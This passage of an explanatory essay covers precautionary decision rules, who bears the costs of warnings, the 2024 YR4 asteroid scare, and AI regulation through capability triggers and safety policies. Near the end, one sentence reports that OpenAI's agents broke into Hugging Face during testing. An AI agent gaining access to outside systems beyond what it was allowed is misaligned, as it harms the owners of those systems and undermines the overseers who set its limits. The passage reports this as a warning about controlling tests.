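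The average depends on how the estimates are weighted, and with equal weights, halving the risk would cost least. Assuming the highest estimate avoids the need for weights, but it lets one alarmed expert determine the policy. If that estimate rose from 4% to 8%, the government would be willing to pay twice as much to remove the risk, even if every other expert remained at 0.2%. Under the regret rule, oddly, adding another option can change how the existing ones rank, even if nobody would choose the new one.

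People can also disagree about which choice is the cautious one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake is dying and nobody knows why. Adding iron acetate might save the lake but would harm land animals that drink from it. One scientist thinks this will work, another thinks the lake will recover anyway, and a third thinks it will die whatever anyone does. Hansson counts the lake's death as a loss of 12 and the harm to the animals as a loss of 5.

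The worst result of adding the chemical is a dead lake and harmed animals, a loss of 17, while the worst result of doing nothing is a loss of 12. Someone who looks only at the worst case should therefore leave the lake alone. But if the chemical would have worked, doing nothing loses 12 instead of 5, a regret of 7. Adding it causes a regret of at most 5, so the regret rule favours adding it. Hansson thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case. Chisholm and Clarke prefer the regret rule because it counts the benefits people miss by being careful.

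The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends planning for the worst case only when people have little or no reliable knowledge of the probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the safe choice guarantees, and face other choices that could realistically lead to unacceptable results. These conditions exclude many cases. People may not mind going without a harmless new food colouring, for example, but those with an incurable disease care very much about what a risky new technology might achieve.

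Any rule still requires judgement about which estimates to take seriously. But a government can often act before experts settle their dispute if a moderate precaution is reasonably good whichever expert is right. For this reason, Chisholm and Clarke recommend measures with a second benefit. For example, a policy against climate change that also reduces local pollution would still do some good if the climate threat turned out to be smaller than feared.

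### Whose costs count

People who agree on the probability of a threat may reasonably want different things, because they have different amounts to lose. Suppose a shepherd loses 1 unit by giving a warning and his neighbours lose 10 between them by responding, while a wolf would make him lose 100 and them another 100. He should then warn when the probability of a wolf is 1%, although they should respond only when it reaches 10%.

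If everyone's costs count equally, the shared threshold is (1 + 10)/(100 + 100), or 5.5%. At a probability of 3%, the shepherd would like the neighbours to come, but their response would cost more than it saved. At 8%, it would save 16 units on average and cost 11. The neighbours would still lose 2 units on average by coming, while the shepherd would gain 7, so he could pay them 3 and leave everyone better off.

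Payments of this kind are a practical way to settle many disputes about warnings. Farmers who have to slaughter healthy animals to stop a disease from spreading will probably report it sooner if the government compensates them. Compensation works less well when people on one side could die. A company that saves money by not strengthening a dam cannot compensate the people who drown. If only a few people lived downstream and many used the electricity, the total benefits of leaving the dam as it is might even outweigh the total harms. A government can reasonably limit the danger that one group may impose on another, even when the total benefits are greater than the harms.

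Officials also have interests of their own. Phillips-Robins mentions the political argument that voters don't reward leaders for spending money now to prevent a disaster in 50 years. Suppose a precaution is worthwhile for the public if the chance of disaster is above 1%, but a minister has only a 20% chance of still being in office when the disaster would happen. If she cares only about losses that happen while she is minister, her threshold is 5%. She may then refuse the precaution when the chance of disaster is 3%, even though she fully believes the warning.

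This is another reason for Jeffrey's division of labour, in which the people who estimate the danger report a probability and leave the decision to others. The people who decide should be accountable to everyone affected and say whose losses they have counted.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

In early 2025, astronomers had to handle a small chance that an asteroid would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. A telescope in Chile had discovered the asteroid, 2024 YR4, on 27 December 2024. The European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) estimates that it was between 40 and 90 metres wide. An asteroid of that size could badly damage a city, but would not threaten humanity.

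Astronomers grade such dangers on the Torino scale, which runs from 0, for no hazard, to 10, for a global catastrophe. The level depends on the probability of an impact and the damage it would do. *2024 YR4* (2026), which describes a search for the asteroid in old telescope images, reports that by 27 January the chance of an impact was above 1% and the asteroid had reached level 3. Levels above 1 are rare. The much larger asteroid Apophis reached level 4 for about a week in 2004.

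The wording of the scale also guides how people respond. Levels 2 to 4 originally described objects as "meriting concern". Rayl (2005) reported that a revision changed this to "meriting attention by astronomers", because astronomers can often settle the matter before anyone else needs to act. NPR (2025) reported that at level 3 the public and officials should also pay attention if the possible impact is less than ten years away. The level itself doesn't depend on the time left, which NASA points out is a limit of the scale. A government needs to know how long it has as well as how likely the impact is.

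The probability kept rising for several weeks. It reached 3.1% on 18 February, the highest that NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger, and fell to 1.5% the next day. By 24 February it was 0.004%, according to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). The European Space Agency's estimate peaked at 2.8%.

It is normal for the estimated chance of an asteroid impact to rise and then suddenly fall, though it may look as if the astronomers made a mistake. Suppose they know only that the asteroid will cross a line 100 times as long as the Earth is wide, and that the Earth is somewhere on that line. If every point is equally likely, the chance of an impact is 1%. If better observations shorten the line to about 33 Earth-widths and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3%. When further observations shorten the line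 enough to exclude the Earth, the chance drops to zero. ESA (2025) explained the rise this way while it was still happening.

This doesn't mean that the astronomers should have raised their estimate earlier. When the chance of impact is 1%, shortening the line to a third of its length leaves the Earth on it about one time in three. The probability has a 1 in 3 chance of rising to 3% and a 2 in 3 chance of falling to zero, so the average is still 1%. Most asteroids drop off the list without reaching 3%, so few people hear of them. About 97 in 100 of those that reach 3% will miss, but that doesn't justify ignoring the next one.

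An international group of space agencies had agreed beforehand on what should happen at different probabilities. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018) gives these limits:

| Action | Probability of impact | Size | Time before impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the public | Above 1% | Above 10 m | No limit |
| Plan a space mission | Above 1% | Above 50 m | Within 50 years |
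| Prepare on the ground | Above 10% | Above 20 m | Within 20 years |

SMPAG describes the 1% threshold for warnings as a compromise between being too alarmist and warning too late. Planning for a space mission starts at a lower probability than emergency planning on the ground, because spacecraft take many years to prepare and planning a mission commits nobody to launching it. Planning on the ground is most useful once astronomers can say roughly where the asteroid would land.

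The asteroid 2024 YR4 passed the threshold for a public warning, and the International Asteroid Warning Network issued a memo on 29 January, CBS News reported. The asteroid was also likely enough to hit Earth, and perhaps large enough, to justify planning a mission, but the probability of impact never came near the 10% needed for preparations on the ground. Astronomers spent more time observing it, and the network stopped its work on the asteroid once the danger had passed. Responding to the false alarm took little effort, and the warning could have given governments several years to prepare if the probability had kept rising.

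There was still a risk of learning too late. The asteroid was moving away, and NASA expected it to be too faint to observe after April 2025 until around June 2028. *2024 YR4* argues that by then it would be too late to prepare a mission to deflect it. If the probability had still been 3% when the asteroid disappeared from view, w would have been high, and it might have been worth starting work on a spacecraft before knowing whether the asteroid would hit.

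Astronomers later showed that people can sometimes reduce w by finding a faster way to study the problem. After they ruled out an impact on the Earth, asteroid 2024 YR4 still had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon, and debris from that impact might have endangered satellites. Two astronomers realised that the James Webb Space Telescope might be able to see the asteroid two years before any other telescope could (Strickland, 2026, *New data shows asteroid 2024 YR4 will narrowly miss the moon*). Their observations in February 2026 showed that it would miss the Moon by about 22,900 kilometres. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) reports that the asteroid cannot hit either body for at least 100 years.

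The European Space Agency expects new telescopes to find more asteroids like this one. Better monitoring will therefore produce more public false alarms, even though it makes a missed threat less likely. If false alarms make people less willing to respond, astronomers will have to explain each time why a 3% danger usually comes to nothing. It helps that their probabilities come from well-tested physics and that a few more nights of observation can settle the question.

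### The evidence dilemma in AI

Governments that want to regulate AI have much less evidence for deciding whether to act now or wait. The International AI Safety Report, a review by about 100 experts that Bengio chairs, calls this choice the "evidence dilemma". Measures taken early on limited evidence may turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective, but governments that wait for conclusive evidence may not have time to protect people. The waiting calculation applies here too, but nobody has a good estimate of w or the probability of harm.

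One response is to decide in advance which observations will lead to which measures. For example, a developer might promise to test whether each new model can help an untrained person make a biological weapon. If a model could, the developer would have to protect it better against theft and limit who can use it. Another response is to require evidence of safety, such as a safety case, before release.

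Rules of the first kind can appeal to both warners and doubters. A doubter who expects dangerous abilities to be decades away should expect the rule to impose little burden until then, and a warner gets a promise of action if those abilities appear sooner. Both can support the rule without agreeing on a probability, as long as they agree on what to test for and how.

A trigger like this can easily come too late. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every six months, and the necessary safeguards take 18 months to build. Work on them has to start when the ability is at one eighth of the dangerous level, because it will double three times before they are ready. If work started only when the ability reached the dangerous level, the model would go without those safeguards for 18 months. If tests missed the ability at first, the work would start even later.

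But an early trigger can be wasteful. If the ability doubled only every three years, a trigger at one eighth of the dangerous level would start the work nine years before the ability became dangerous. Limits based on computing power, such as those that The Future Society proposed in 2023, have a similar problem because they measure how much computation went into a model, not what it can do. A government can reduce the waste by attaching only cheap measures, such as more testing, to the early trigger and keeping restrictions for later ones.

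It also matters who has to prove that a trigger has been reached. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks, Reuters reported. OpenAI strengthened its controls without waiting for proof, in effect putting the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to treat the model as safe. In September it classified the model as critical and let only a small group of testers use its full abilities, according to Axios. But OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face in July, so a rule about a model's level does not replace careful control of tests.

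Companies can also change their own rules. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One argument for the change is that a pause by one company may do little good if a less careful one overtakes it. But the change weakens the commitment to pause most when competition is close, which is also when companies have the least time to build safeguards.

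California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety rules and follow them. They have to explain how they decide whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, but they choose the thresholds themselves. A company can change a threshold it finds inconvenient if it publishes the revised rules and its reasons within 30 days.
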